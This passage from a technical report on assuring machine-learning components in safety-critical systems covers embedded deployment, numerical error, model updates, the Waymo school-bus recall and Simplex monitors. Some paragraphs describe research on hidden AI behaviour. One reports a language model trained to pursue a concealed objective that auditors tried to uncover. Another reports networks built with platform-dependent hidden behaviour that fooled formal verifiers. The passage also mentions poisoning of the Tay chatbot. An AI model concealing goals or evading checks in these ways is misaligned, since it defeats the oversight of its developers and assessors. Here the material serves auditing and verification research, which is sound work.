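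Where a readable model is less accurate than an opaque one, overall accuracy does not settle which is safer. Suppose two detectors are tested on 10,000 pedestrians, 2,000 of them at night. The readable detector misses 1,000 people and the opaque one misses 100, or 1%. Developers can see from the readable detector's rules that it depends on daylight. If 960 of its misses happen at night, they can restrict it to daytime, where it misses 40 of 8,000 people, or 0.5%. The opaque detector may then be the worse choice for a daytime shuttle. But developers can only restrict a model like this if its failures have a common cause that someone can recognise on the road. They might also have found this weakness without reading the rules, by testing the detector separately at night.

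Salay and Czarnecki propose a rule that allows for both kinds of data. Developers should choose the most interpretable type of model that is expressive enough for the function, and must justify anything less interpretable in the safety case. The developers of a pedestrian detector could probably justify a deep network, but it would be much harder to justify one for predicting brake wear from six sensor readings.

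### Aspirin and the untested case

The argument for requiring understanding is that tests cover only the inputs someone has tried, so an assessor needs a reason to expect the software to treat other inputs similarly. For hand-written code, reviewers can find that reason by reading the code. If a program compares altitude with 500 feet, they know that 600 and 700 feet will take the same branch, so one test can stand for many. Statistics can replace this reasoning only for inputs drawn from the same mix as the test inputs, and the pneumonia model shows how putting a system into use can change that mix. On this view, a network's test record is reliable until conditions change, and nobody can tell which changes matter. Borg concludes that developers must find ways to explain why such systems are safe before anyone can certify them.

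Others argue, by comparison with medicine, that safety does not require understanding how a network works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they still do not fully know why lithium steadies the mood of people with bipolar disorder. Regulators approve medicines mainly on trial evidence that they work and are acceptably safe. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that the same standard should apply to medical AI, and that demanding explanations could deprive patients of more accurate systems.

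In medicine, too, a convincing mechanism can mislead. In the 1980s doctors knew that irregular heartbeats after a heart attack often preceded sudden death, and that the drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed them, so the case for using the drugs seemed sound. When researchers tested the drugs against a placebo, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took the placebo. The drugs did suppress the irregular beats, and researchers found the harm only by counting deaths. Someone who approved a network because its circuits looked sensible could make the same kind of mistake.

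The comparison with medicine has limits. A tablet made next year contains the same molecule as the one in the trial, whereas a retrained network is in effect a new substance. Doctors also use knowledge of mechanisms when they go beyond the trials, for example by giving a patient with failing kidneys a lower dose of a drug that the kidneys remove. Most importantly, drug trials measure fairly frequent events. If none of 3,000 patients has a certain side effect, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about one in 1,000 for its rate, which may be acceptable for a useful medicine but is far too weak to show that a system meets the billion-hour target.

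How much the dispute matters therefore depends on the failure rate that the safety analysis allows. Developers of the taxiing system that looks for No Entry signs could test directly whether it stays within the limit on missed signs. If the network stays fixed and the airports stay similar, it is hard to see what an explanation of its weights would add to a successful test. No such test is possible for catastrophic failures, so those who demand understanding are right that some other evidence is needed. But heat maps and circuit diagrams that cover only part of a model's behaviour can't provide it. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) asks for a level of explanation that fits the safety and operational context.

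An experiment could settle much of the remaining disagreement over whether understanding helps people predict behaviour in untested conditions. Researchers could train 20 detectors with equal test scores, then give one group of engineers the test results and another group the same results plus the best available explanations. Both groups would predict which detectors will fail in fog, on unfamiliar streets or with a new camera, and the researchers would then test the detectors in those conditions. To make the comparison fair, the first group should receive as much money for extra testing as the explanations cost. If the second group's predictions were clearly better, explanations should count as evidence in the safety case. If they were no better, an assessor would have no reason to give the explanations weight, though they would still be useful for debugging.

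In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams tried to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and ordinary questioning. The fourth team, which could only question the model, failed. Access beyond ordinary testing helped, but since the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, the result doesn't show how much of their success came from understanding the network.

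## From training run to embedded code

Developers usually test, verify and explain a network in its original trained form, on a large computer with a graphics processor. The computer in a helicopter or car runs a version that several tools have converted, compressed and compiled for a much smaller chip. Evidence about the trained network applies to this version only if the tools left the network's behaviour unchanged, or if someone can show that the changes don't matter.

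*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes how one network was taken from training to a chip. Helicopters have no sensor for their weight, so operators add up pessimistic figures for the airframe, crew, fuel and load. The researchers, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, trained a network to estimate the weight at take-off from 14 measurements, such as speed and engine power, each taken 25 times at half-second intervals. On 2,110 test samples, the average error was 1.9% of the maximum take-off weight, within the limit of 3%.

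### Silent errors in training

Some errors arise before training starts. Many photographs are stored with a tag that specifies how to rotate them for upright display. If the labelling tool applies this rotation and the training program doesn't, every box drawn around an object ends up on the wrong part of the picture. Parmar and colleagues showed in 2022 that several popular image libraries skip the smoothing needed when shrinking an image, so the same photograph comes out differently depending on the library. A network trained with one library and installed with another therefore receives images that differ slightly from those it was trained on.

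Training programs often use several processes to load images and alter them at random, for instance by cropping them, to give the network more varied examples. In 2021 Tanel Pärnamaa pointed out that these processes could all draw the same "random" numbers in programs that combined PyTorch, a widely used training framework, with the numerical library NumPy. With four processes, each random choice then occurred four times. He found the mistake in more than 95% of the public projects he checked that used this combination. The programs didn't crash and the networks still learned, but from less varied images than the developers intended.

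Training is also hard to repeat. An engineer who compiles the same C code twice can get identical files, but a graphics processor may add numbers in a different order each time, and the small rounding differences grow over many weight updates. Pham and colleagues reported in 2020 that training runs with identical data, settings and random seeds differed by up to 2.9 percentage points in accuracy, and by up to 52.4 points on a single class. An assessor therefore can't check a weights file by retraining the network and comparing the results, unless the developers fixed the order of addition from the start, which slows training.

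PyTorch has its own compiler, which turns a model into faster code. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies 116 confirmed bugs that made compiled models give wrong outputs without any error message. A bug of this kind kept the language model OLMo from converging during training. About a fifth of the 116 involved operations that overwrite data. For example, suppose two names, a and b, refer to the same block of memory, and a program doubles a before reading b. If the compiler doesn't account for the shared memory, the compiled code may read b first and get the old value.

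In the year to April 2025, 57 of the 138 high-priority reports about the compiler concerned wrong outputs. Five existing testing tools together caught only 33.8% of the bugs in the researchers' benchmark, and a new tool that Li and colleagues wrote found 23 more. These counts make it unsafe to assume that the compiler preserves a model's behaviour, though they don't give the chance that a bug affects any particular model.

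### Tool qualification

Ordinary compilers have silent bugs too. In 2011 Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in C compilers, found by compiling random programs. Aviation deals with this through tool qualification. Under DO-178C, developers must qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks its output. To do so, they supply evidence that the tool works, as set out in a companion document, DO-330. The requirements are strictest for tools that could put an error into the flight software.

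Most developers don't qualify their C compiler, because they test the compiled program against its requirements anyway. At Level A they must also examine any machine code that they can't trace directly to the source. The CompCert compiler offers stronger grounds for trust, since its developers have proved mathematically that its main stages preserve the meaning of the source code. Valot and colleagues generated the C code for the helicopter network with a qualified tool, Scade, so they did not run low-level tests on it.

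A training framework falls outside this scheme. It has no source code whose meaning it should preserve, and developers check its output, the trained network, on separate test data. This check is legitimate but incomplete. Even if all 2,110 helicopter samples had been independent and every estimate acceptable, the 3/n rule would still allow one unacceptable estimate in about 700. A framework bug that affects only inputs rarer than that could therefore go undetected. If the repeated random numbers lowered a pedestrian detector's accuracy by one percentage point, the detector might still meet its requirement, leaving the bug unnoticed.

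### What an exchange file leaves open

The training framework exports a trained network as a file. If the file contains only the network, it may not specify how to prepare the input. For example, the OpenCV image library stores the blue value of each pixel first, while most others store red first, so a detector can receive a red coat as a blue one.

Developers often use the Open Neural Network Exchange format (ONNX) to move a network between tools. An ONNX file describes the network as a graph whose nodes are operations such as matrix multiplication. A program called an exporter translates the original model into these operations, and it can introduce errors. Jajal and colleagues found in 2024 that a third of the reported failures of ONNX converters involved models that behaved incorrectly, rather than crashes. According to ONNX's security documentation, loading a file doesn't automatically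 run the format's checker, and a file that passes the checker can still contain nodes that violate the specification.

Even a correct ONNX file doesn't fully determine a network's outputs. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four levels of detail in describing a network.

| What the description fixes | What can still differ |
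|---|---|
| The mathematics | Whether 127 + 1 in 8-bit integers gives 127 or −128 |
| Also the number format and what happens on overflow | The order of additions |
| Also the order of every operation and the approximations used | When the processor rounds |
| Also how the processor carries out each operation | Nothing |

They place ONNX at the top level and note that some of its definitions lack even mathematical details. The alternative, reconstructing everything the training framework does, would take a great deal of work that the framework's next version would make obsolete.

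Engineers also change networks to suit the target. The two open-source code generators in the 2025 study couldn't handle the type of layer in the weight estimator, so the researchers rebuilt the network by hand in Scade. For the 2026 version, they also replaced a smooth S-shaped function, which is slow to compute, with one that clips its input to the range 0 to 1. For an input of 0, the old function gives 0.5 and the new one gives 0, so the result is a different network that may need further training to meet its requirements. A reviewer then compares the Scade design with the ONNX file by inspection, which is feasible for one small network but much harder for an image network with a hundred layers.

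### Fewer bits

Quantisation stores a network's numbers in fewer bits to save memory and time. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values and eight bits only 256, so quantisation rounds each number to the nearest available value.

Valot and colleagues worked out how far the quantised network in an earlier version of the weight estimator could deviate from the trained network and still meet its requirements. The trained network had an average error of 0.053 on its output scale, and the limit was 0.07. If no output of the quantised network differs from the original by more than 0.017, its average error can't exceed 0.053 + 0.017 = 0.07. The strictest requirement allowed a difference of 0.008. The table shows the largest difference over 4,288 samples.

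| Number format | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, on an avionics chip | 0.0000007 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | yes |
| 16-bit floating point with fewer digits (bfloat16) | 0.02 | no |
| 16-bit integers | 0.0004 | yes |
| 14-bit integers | 0.002 | yes |
| 12-bit integers | 0.02 | no |
| 10-bit integers | 0.03 | no |

But the limit of 0.008 looks too high. It comes from a requirement on how much of the variation in true weight the network explains. The formula uses the network's average signed error of −0.017, in which overestimates and underestimates partly cancel. Using the signed error is correct only if quantisation shifts every output by the same amount. If quantisation can make each individual error worse, the formula should use the average absolute error of 0.053, which lowers the limit to about 0.003. The 14-bit and 16-bit integers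 would still pass, but ordinary 16-bit floating point would be borderline.

The largest difference between the outputs of the trained model and the embedded version is more useful to an assessor than the change in overall accuracy. Hooker and colleagues found in 2019 that compressed image networks could keep nearly the same overall accuracy while doing much worse on a small set of unusual images.

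### One sum, two answers

Most networks use 32-bit floating point, which stores roughly seven significant digits and a scale factor. Near 100,000,000, the available numbers are 8 apart. The computer therefore rounds 100,000,001 back to 100,000,000, and

(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

A network adds up thousands of products in each layer, and compilers and processors rearrange these additions to save time. This usually changes the result only very slightly, but the change can matter when a score is almost exactly at the detection threshold.

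The result also depends on when the processor rounds. Many chips have a fused multiply-add instruction, which calculates x × y + z and rounds once at the end instead of after each step. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 gives 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01 if the computer rounds after multiplying, and 0.0088 if it rounds only at the end.

Valot and colleagues required the installed helicopter network to match the trained network's output bit for bit. They made nine builds for two avionics processors, using three compilers and various settings, and eight matched on the whole test set. The ninth used fused multiply-add, and the same compiler produced a matching build when the researchers disabled that instruction. Four of the matching builds used 16-bit integers, which can't exactly reproduce 32-bit results, so they were presumably compared with a 16-bit integer reference. Exact agreement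 lets the developers reuse the accuracy measurements from the trained network, although 2,110 matching outputs can't rule out a difference on rarer inputs.

### Proofs that fail on the real computer

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested proofs that ignore rounding, using image networks with ordinary robust training. They dimmed an image until a verifier could only just prove that no permitted change would alter the network's answer. They then searched the permitted changes and found some that did alter it when the network ran in PyTorch. Each way of computing the network's layers had its own rounding errors and needed its own search.

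In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks with hidden behaviour that depends on the computer running them. With the same weights, one network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. All ten verifier set-ups, including versions of β-CROWN, a forerunner of the 2026 competition winner, missed the hidden behaviour in networks of this type. Their proofs were correct for exact arithmetic, but the networks behaved differently when run on a computer.

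Another of their networks scored 98.11% when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time and 0.11% when the same processor handled one at a time. All the verifiers detected this failure. A tester who ran the images in batches to save time would have missed it, even though a car's camera delivers images one at a time.

A developer is unlikely to produce such a network by accident, and Jia and Rinard had to bring their images extremely close to the point where the proof fails. For ordinary networks, a reasonable remedy is to prove that the right answer scores higher than any other by more than the largest possible rounding error. This requires calculating that error for the actual chip. Szász and colleagues note that bound propagation gives valid results for the installed network if it uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding as that network, which is possible only if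 these are fixed. They expect the general problem, where the order can vary, to be very hard to compute.

Another option is to use integers, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no sum overflows. For the helicopter network, Valot and colleagues used interval arithmetic to prove that the intermediate values fit the chosen number formats. Interval arithmetic is a poor tool for robustness proofs because the ranges it computes are too wide, but this matters less here, since a range that is somewhat too wide may still fit the format.

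### A traceable route to the chip

Engineers from industry and research institutes are writing a safety profile of ONNX, called SONNX, that removes the format's ambiguities. Jenn presented its aims and first results in *SONNX*, a 2026 conference talk. A related project, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, specifies a subset of the operations in words and in formal logic, and proves the implementations correct.

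Although Valot contributed to SONNX, Valot and colleagues object that few machine-learning developers use the new format and that a fixed algorithm for each operation rules out optimisations for particular hardware. The loss of speed matters little for a small weight estimator but could be serious for a camera network. But exact replication and valid proofs require a fixed order of operations, so a developer who gives it up needs other evidence that the differences are harmless.

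Code generators can also make the later steps easier to follow. ACETONE translates a network into C code designed for traceability and timing analysis, and *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (2026) adapts it to multi-core processors. emmtrix's *New Open-Source Release* (2026) announces a generator that, according to the vendor, converts ONNX files into C with no dynamic memory and a memory layout fixed in advance.

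Large image networks need an accelerator, a chip specialised for matrix multiplication. The Versatile Tensor Accelerator is an open design that engineers can load onto a reconfigurable chip. Its original compiler, TVM, transforms a network so many times that the result is hard to trace, and the TVM project has dropped support for the accelerator. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) presents a replacement compiler that saves the result of each step for inspection.

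The accelerator multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products in 32 bits. No product exceeds 128 × 128 = 16,384, so the accelerator can add about 131,000 of them without overflow. It then reduces the sum to 8 bits. If the compiler failed to scale down a sum of 300 before this step, and the chip kept only the lowest 8 bits, the result would be 44. An inspector could find such a mistake in the intermediate files. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues have so far demonstrated the compiler only in simulators, on LeNet-5, a small 1990s network for reading handwritten digits.

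### Fixed operations, variable time

The helicopter network has the fixed workload that Karpathy described. Its loops always run the same number of times, and where the code branches, both branches take the same amount of time. The software therefore introduces no variation in running time, and developers can reserve all the memory in advance. The network must produce an estimate within 1 millisecond, and Valot and colleagues report that speed was not a problem.

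Certification requires the worst-case execution time, an upper limit that holds for any input and any state of the processor. The researchers measured running times but left this limit for later work, because the same software can take different amounts of time on the same processor. One cause is the cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. When a number isn't in the cache, the processor has to fetch it from main memory. If each fetch takes 100 clock cycles, 9,000 fetches take 900,000 cycles, which is a full millisecond at 900 MHz. Programs on other cores can also delay the fetches by competing for the same memory. Even the input can affect the time, because some processors take many times longer than usual to do arithmetic with extremely small numbers.

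The workload of many modern models varies with the input. An object detector typically proposes many overlapping boxes, and conventional code compares them in pairs to remove duplicates. With 100 boxes there are up to 4,950 comparisons, and with 1,000 boxes up to 499,500, so the detector may be slowest at a crowded crossing. Developers can limit the number of boxes, but must show that the limit doesn't discard a pedestrian. Language models, including those that write reasons for a car's actions, run once for every word or part of a word they produce. A 40-word reason takes roughly four times as long to write as a 10-word one, and the memory needed for the text so far grows with each word.

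## Repairing and updating a trained model

The thrust-reverser code kept the reversers shut after a gentle touchdown on a wet runway. Engineers could repair it by adding a condition D, that the wheels are spinning, so that the expression becomes "A and (B or C or D)". Of the 16 combinations of the four conditions, the patch changes the result for exactly one, in which the lever is pulled, there is no weight on either side and the wheels are spinning. A reviewer can confirm that this is the intended case, link the new condition to a corrected requirement and rerun the tests that involve this line. Comparing the old and new source files shows that nothing else changed. Patches to hand-written code can also have distant effects, but engineers can trace many of them by following the code.

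Developers who find that a pedestrian detector misses wheelchair users add pictures of wheelchair users to the training data and retrain, either from scratch or from the existing weights, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. Retraining can change every weight, including those that help detect children and people on foot. Comparing the old and new weights files would reveal millions of small differences, and a reviewer couldn't tell which of them fixed the problem. Engineers normally work out which parts of a program a patch affects and retest those, but retraining usually affects the whole network.

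### New errors after an update

Suppose an update raises a detector's accuracy on 10,000 test pedestrians from 99.0% to 99.2%, so that it misses 80 people instead of 100. The table shows three of the ways this could happen.

| Missed by both versions | Repaired by the update | Newly missed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 0 |
| 40 | 60 | 40 |
| 0 | 100 | 80 |

In the last row, the new version fails on 0.8% of the test cases, all of which the old version handled correctly. Researchers call such cases negative flips, and *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as their share of all test cases. This rate can't exceed the new model's error rate. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) therefore also divides the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate, which gives the share of the new model's errors that the update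 caused. In the table, that share is 0%, 50% and 100%.

The number of flips also affects how strongly an improvement suggests that the new detector is better. In the first row, all 20 changes are for the better, which would happen about once in a million times if each change were equally likely to be for better or worse. In the last row, 100 of 180 changes are for the better. A result at least that good would happen by chance about once in 13 times, so the new detector may be no better than the old one.

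In an experiment from *Positive-Congruent Training*, replacing an 18-layer image network with a 50-layer one cut the error rate on ImageNet from about 30% to about 25%. But the larger network also got some images wrong that the smaller one had got right. These negative flips were about 4% of all the images and roughly one in six of the larger network's errors. Adding training data can also cause negative flips. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports a high negative flip rate when developers simply train again on the old and new data together.

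According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips are most likely when developers add new categories. A developer who adds "scooter rider" to a detector so that it stops classifying these riders as pedestrians should therefore check that it still detects pedestrians. Flips can also affect images on which the old model was highly confident, so testing only borderline cases isn't enough. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes a less visible loss, in which the new model still classifies an image correctly but an attacker can now fool it with a small change that would not have fooled the old model.

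Several methods reduce negative flips. One penalises the new model during training for departing from the old model's outputs, more heavily on examples that the old model got right. In the ImageNet experiment, this lowered the negative flip rate from about 4% to about 3%, but it also reduced the gain in accuracy. Weight interpolation mixes the old and new models' weights, so that a weight of 0.2 in the old model and 0.6 in the new one might become 0.4. Averaging the outputs of several networks also reduces flips but multiplies the computing time. None of these methods reduces the rate to zero, and developers can count flips only on cases they have collected.

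Developers can also keep a list of critical cases and reject any version that fails a case the previous version passed, as programmers do with conventional regression tests. This protects the listed cases. But if developers keep retraining until the model passes every case, the list has in effect become training data, and passing it is little evidence that the model handles similar, unlisted cases.

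### Editing weights directly

Instead of retraining, developers can calculate a change to a few weights that corrects a particular error. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W. For an input k it should produce v, but it produces Wk. The smallest change that corrects this gives

W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k).

The correction also changes the layer's output for any other input x by (v − Wk)(k · x) / (k · k), so the side effect depends on how much x overlaps with k. In the earlier two-neuron layer, "wheel" was (1, 0) and "dog" was (−0.5, 0.87). An edit that raises the next layer's response to a wheel by 1 lowers its responses to a dog and an umbrella by 0.5 each. Only inputs at right angles to k are unaffected, and a layer that represents more concepts than it has neurons can't keep them all at right angles to each other.

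Meng and colleagues used a refined version of this formula in 2022 to make a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A year earlier, Santurkar and colleagues had edited image classifiers in a similar way using very few examples, for instance to make them treat a snow-covered road like an ordinary one. However, Yang and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single edit can leave a language model unable to produce sensible text, and other researchers have found that a model's general abilities decline as edits accumulate.

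Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021) developed a repair method that finds a small change to one layer and proves that the changed network's output is correct for every input in a chosen region. They applied it to one of the ACAS Xu networks. Their method is the closest equivalent to the reverser patch, but the proof covers only the chosen region. The repaired network can make new errors outside that region, so developers have to test it again.

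### School buses in Austin

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around its front and past the stop arm while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

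The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to search its bus camera footage, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. In its 20 November letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, or about 1.5 a week. In one, a car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

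Waymo gave its explanation in its December recall notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature to stop them obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and the car drove on to clear the road. The feature had not caused this behaviour until the prediction software changed. Waymo doesn't say whether the change involved a retrained network, but the result was a regression of the kind described above.

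Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, after noticing that more cars were passing stopped buses. Between 5 and 17 November they installed an update that prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over clearing its way. The recall on 10 December covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the update. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

Five of the 19 Austin violations happened after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. These five are weak evidence that the repair failed, because some cars didn't receive it until 17 November. The district's count had reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, and the later violations are stronger evidence.

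The fault may not explain all the earlier violations either. Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September, and the August release reached most of the fleet only in the middle of that month. But Austin's count starts with the first week of classes in August, and Atlanta's schools counted nine violations from May 2025 onwards, as Education Week (2026) reports.

In early December, the Austin district tried to help by lending Waymo a car park and seven school buses of different makes. Waymo brought two cars and collected data for four hours. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, later told a Senate hearing that the company was working with the district to record different lighting patterns and conditions (Medill on the Hill, *Tesla, Waymo execs testify in Senate's self-driving vehicles debate*, 2026). The district's transport director said that two or three more violations followed the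 session. Waymo has not said when a version trained on the data reached the road, so these violations do not show that the training failed. A bus in a car park also lacks the surrounding traffic that may have confused the cars.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

One of the later violations had a different cause, at least in part. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives a preliminary account. On 12 January 2026, in clear daylight, an empty Waymo car came towards a school bus that was picking up students in Austin. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended both stop arms. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop.

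Three cars then passed the bus in another lane. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed before the assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

The software stopped and waited, but a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. This differs from the fault in the recall notice, where cars drove on without human input. However, the software needed help to interpret an ordinary school bus in good light, and it acted on the wrong answer even though the stop arms were still extended. Better training might reduce the number of such questions, but it would not correct a wrong answer. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and its account does not explain another violation two days later.

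On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had fixed the problem. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), and most of the incidents happened after Waymo said that every car had the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That period includes roughly 20 school weeks, in which Austin alone would have had about 30 violations at its earlier rate of 1.5 a week. The lack of citations suggests a real improvement, although not every violation leads to a citation and the claim is Waymo's own. It doesn't show which of the changes was responsible.

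Koopman speculates that end-to-end learning helps explain why the problem lasted so long. In this approach, developers train one large system to go from sensor data to driving decisions. Such a system can acquire sophisticated behaviour with less design work, but if it learns something bad, developers may struggle to find the training data that will change it. Waymo instead attributed the first fault to a conflict between two functions, which its engineers could identify and put in order of priority within weeks. That explanation doesn't cover the violations after November, so Koopman could still be right about those.

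The two sides also disagree about how bad the record was. Waymo said in December that its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Koopman roughly estimates in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, so Waymo's 24 is a small number, but its cars are also a small part of the traffic. A fair comparison requires knowing how often the cars meet a stopped school bus. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for each vehicle.

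Waymo could have limited the risk without repairing the software. The Austin district asked it to keep its cars off the roads while school buses were running, about eight hours each school day, but Waymo refused. It did restrict its service after two other faults in 2026. When cars drove into standing water, it tightened its weather limits and changed its maps (NHTSA, 2026). When cars entered closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving. An operator can impose such restrictions immediately, and their effects are much easier to predict than those of retraining.

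### How much old mileage still counts

Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, a month before the release that caused the school-bus fault. Koopman pointed out that if the fault was new, the earlier miles were driven by different software and did not predict how the new version would behave around school buses. The recall notice confirms that the fault was new.

Old evidence can still count if developers can limit the number of negative flips. Every failure of a new version is either one that the old version would have had too or a negative flip, so

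P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(negative flip).

If the old version fails in at most 2 of 10,000 cases and developers can show that negative flips occur in at most 1 of 10,000, the new version fails in at most 3 of 10,000. By the 3/n rule, showing that negative flips are this rare takes 30,000 independent cases without one. These tests take less work than the original ones, because developers can run both versions on unlabelled recordings and examine only the cases where they disagree.

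Developers may not need this formula for a network that only interprets images. The system that detects No Entry signs needed 15,000 approaches without a missed sign. If its developers kept the recordings, they can run a retrained network on the same images within hours. If the retrained network misses no signs, the result supports the same limit as before, provided that nobody used the recordings to train it or to choose between versions.

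Recorded drives are less useful for testing software that controls a car. If the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, the car behind it in the recording will not react, so the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. Developers then need a simulator instead.

Earlier updates also provide evidence. If 30 updates in a row caused no serious new fault, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 10% for the chance that the next one will, assuming it is a similar kind of update. This limit is useful for judging a company's release process, but far too weak to support a claim about rare accidents.

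Most evidence that doesn't depend on the weights remains valid after retraining. This includes the hazard analysis, the requirements, the description of operating conditions and the tests of the inference program, as long as the update doesn't change what they cover. Developers have to repeat the proofs, the checks on the quantised version and any explanation of how the network works. For a small network, repeating the proofs may take only minutes.

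### Predetermined change control plans

Regulators normally review a significant change to an approved product before the manufacturer can sell the new version. A model retrained every few months could be under review almost continuously. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, offers an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes its planned updates when it first applies, and the FDA approves the plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then release updates that stay within the plan without applying again. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve these plans in December 2022, and the agency published its final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later.

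A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and specifies whether they will apply to every device or differ between hospitals. The modification protocol describes how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and distribute the update, and specifies the results the new version must achieve. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks. All the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

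The FDA illustrated the idea in 2019 with software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient is becoming unstable. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms, as long as it detects at least as many genuine emergencies. If the manufacturer later finds that the model can predict instability 15 minutes in advance and wants to advertise this, it must apply again because the plan didn't include that claim.

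An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in 2020. It helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart, and its plan covers later improvements to the algorithms. Uptake has been slow. Of the more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices the FDA had authorised by 2025, only a small minority, probably some dozens, had such a plan.

The protection a plan gives depends on its acceptance tests. A requirement on average sensitivity allows negative flips, so an update could detect more emergencies overall but miss some in a group of patients that the old version handled well. Separate limits for important groups and a limit on negative flips would address this. The protocol should compare every version with the one the FDA reviewed, because if each version may be one percentage point less sensitive than the last, ten updates could lower sensitivity from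 95% to 85%. Manufacturers also need fresh test data from time to time.

Even a good plan can test only for regressions that someone has thought of. Waymo's August release changed how its cars predict the intentions of other road users. A plan for such changes would have caught the fault only if its tests had included cars waiting at a stopped school bus.

### Learning in operation

A model could also keep learning while it is in use, but safety rules mostly exclude this. EASA's machine learning guidance, for example, covers only models that developers train and freeze before approval. If 1,000 aircraft each adjusted their own weights, they would soon be running 1,000 different networks, none of which the assessor had examined. The FDA's plans can include automatic updates, but only within limits and subject to tests that the manufacturer has set in advance.

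A model in operation also rarely receives correct answers to learn from. A detector that misses a pedestrian usually gets no signal that anyone was there, and if it trains on its own output, it will reinforce the mistake. Someone could also deliberately feed the model misleading data. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages within a day of its release. Developers avoid most of these problems by collecting data from the vehicles, checking it and retraining the model centrally, which gives them one new version to test before any vehicle uses it.

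## Monitors and fallbacks around the network

Retraining can introduce new errors, and testing can't rule out rare ones. Engineers can limit the harm by letting the network propose actions and giving a much simpler, conventionally certified program the power to overrule it. This design, called the Simplex architecture, is older than modern deep learning. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant for safely testing new and complex controllers on safety-critical systems. *GURU* (2026) cites later uses in aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

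Adding monitors and fallbacks leaves the network as hard to verify as before. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes their aim as letting the network control the system only while the conditions for its safe use hold.

### One cycle in a shuttle bus

For example, suppose a driverless shuttle is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). Ten times a second, a neural network uses camera images to propose a speed and a steering angle. The simple program uses a laser scanner, which measures the distance to the nearest object in the shuttle's path but can't tell what the object is.

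At the start of each cycle, conventional code checks that the camera image is recent and properly exposed, and that the shuttle is still on its approved route. The network then proposes an action, such as continuing at 10 m/s.

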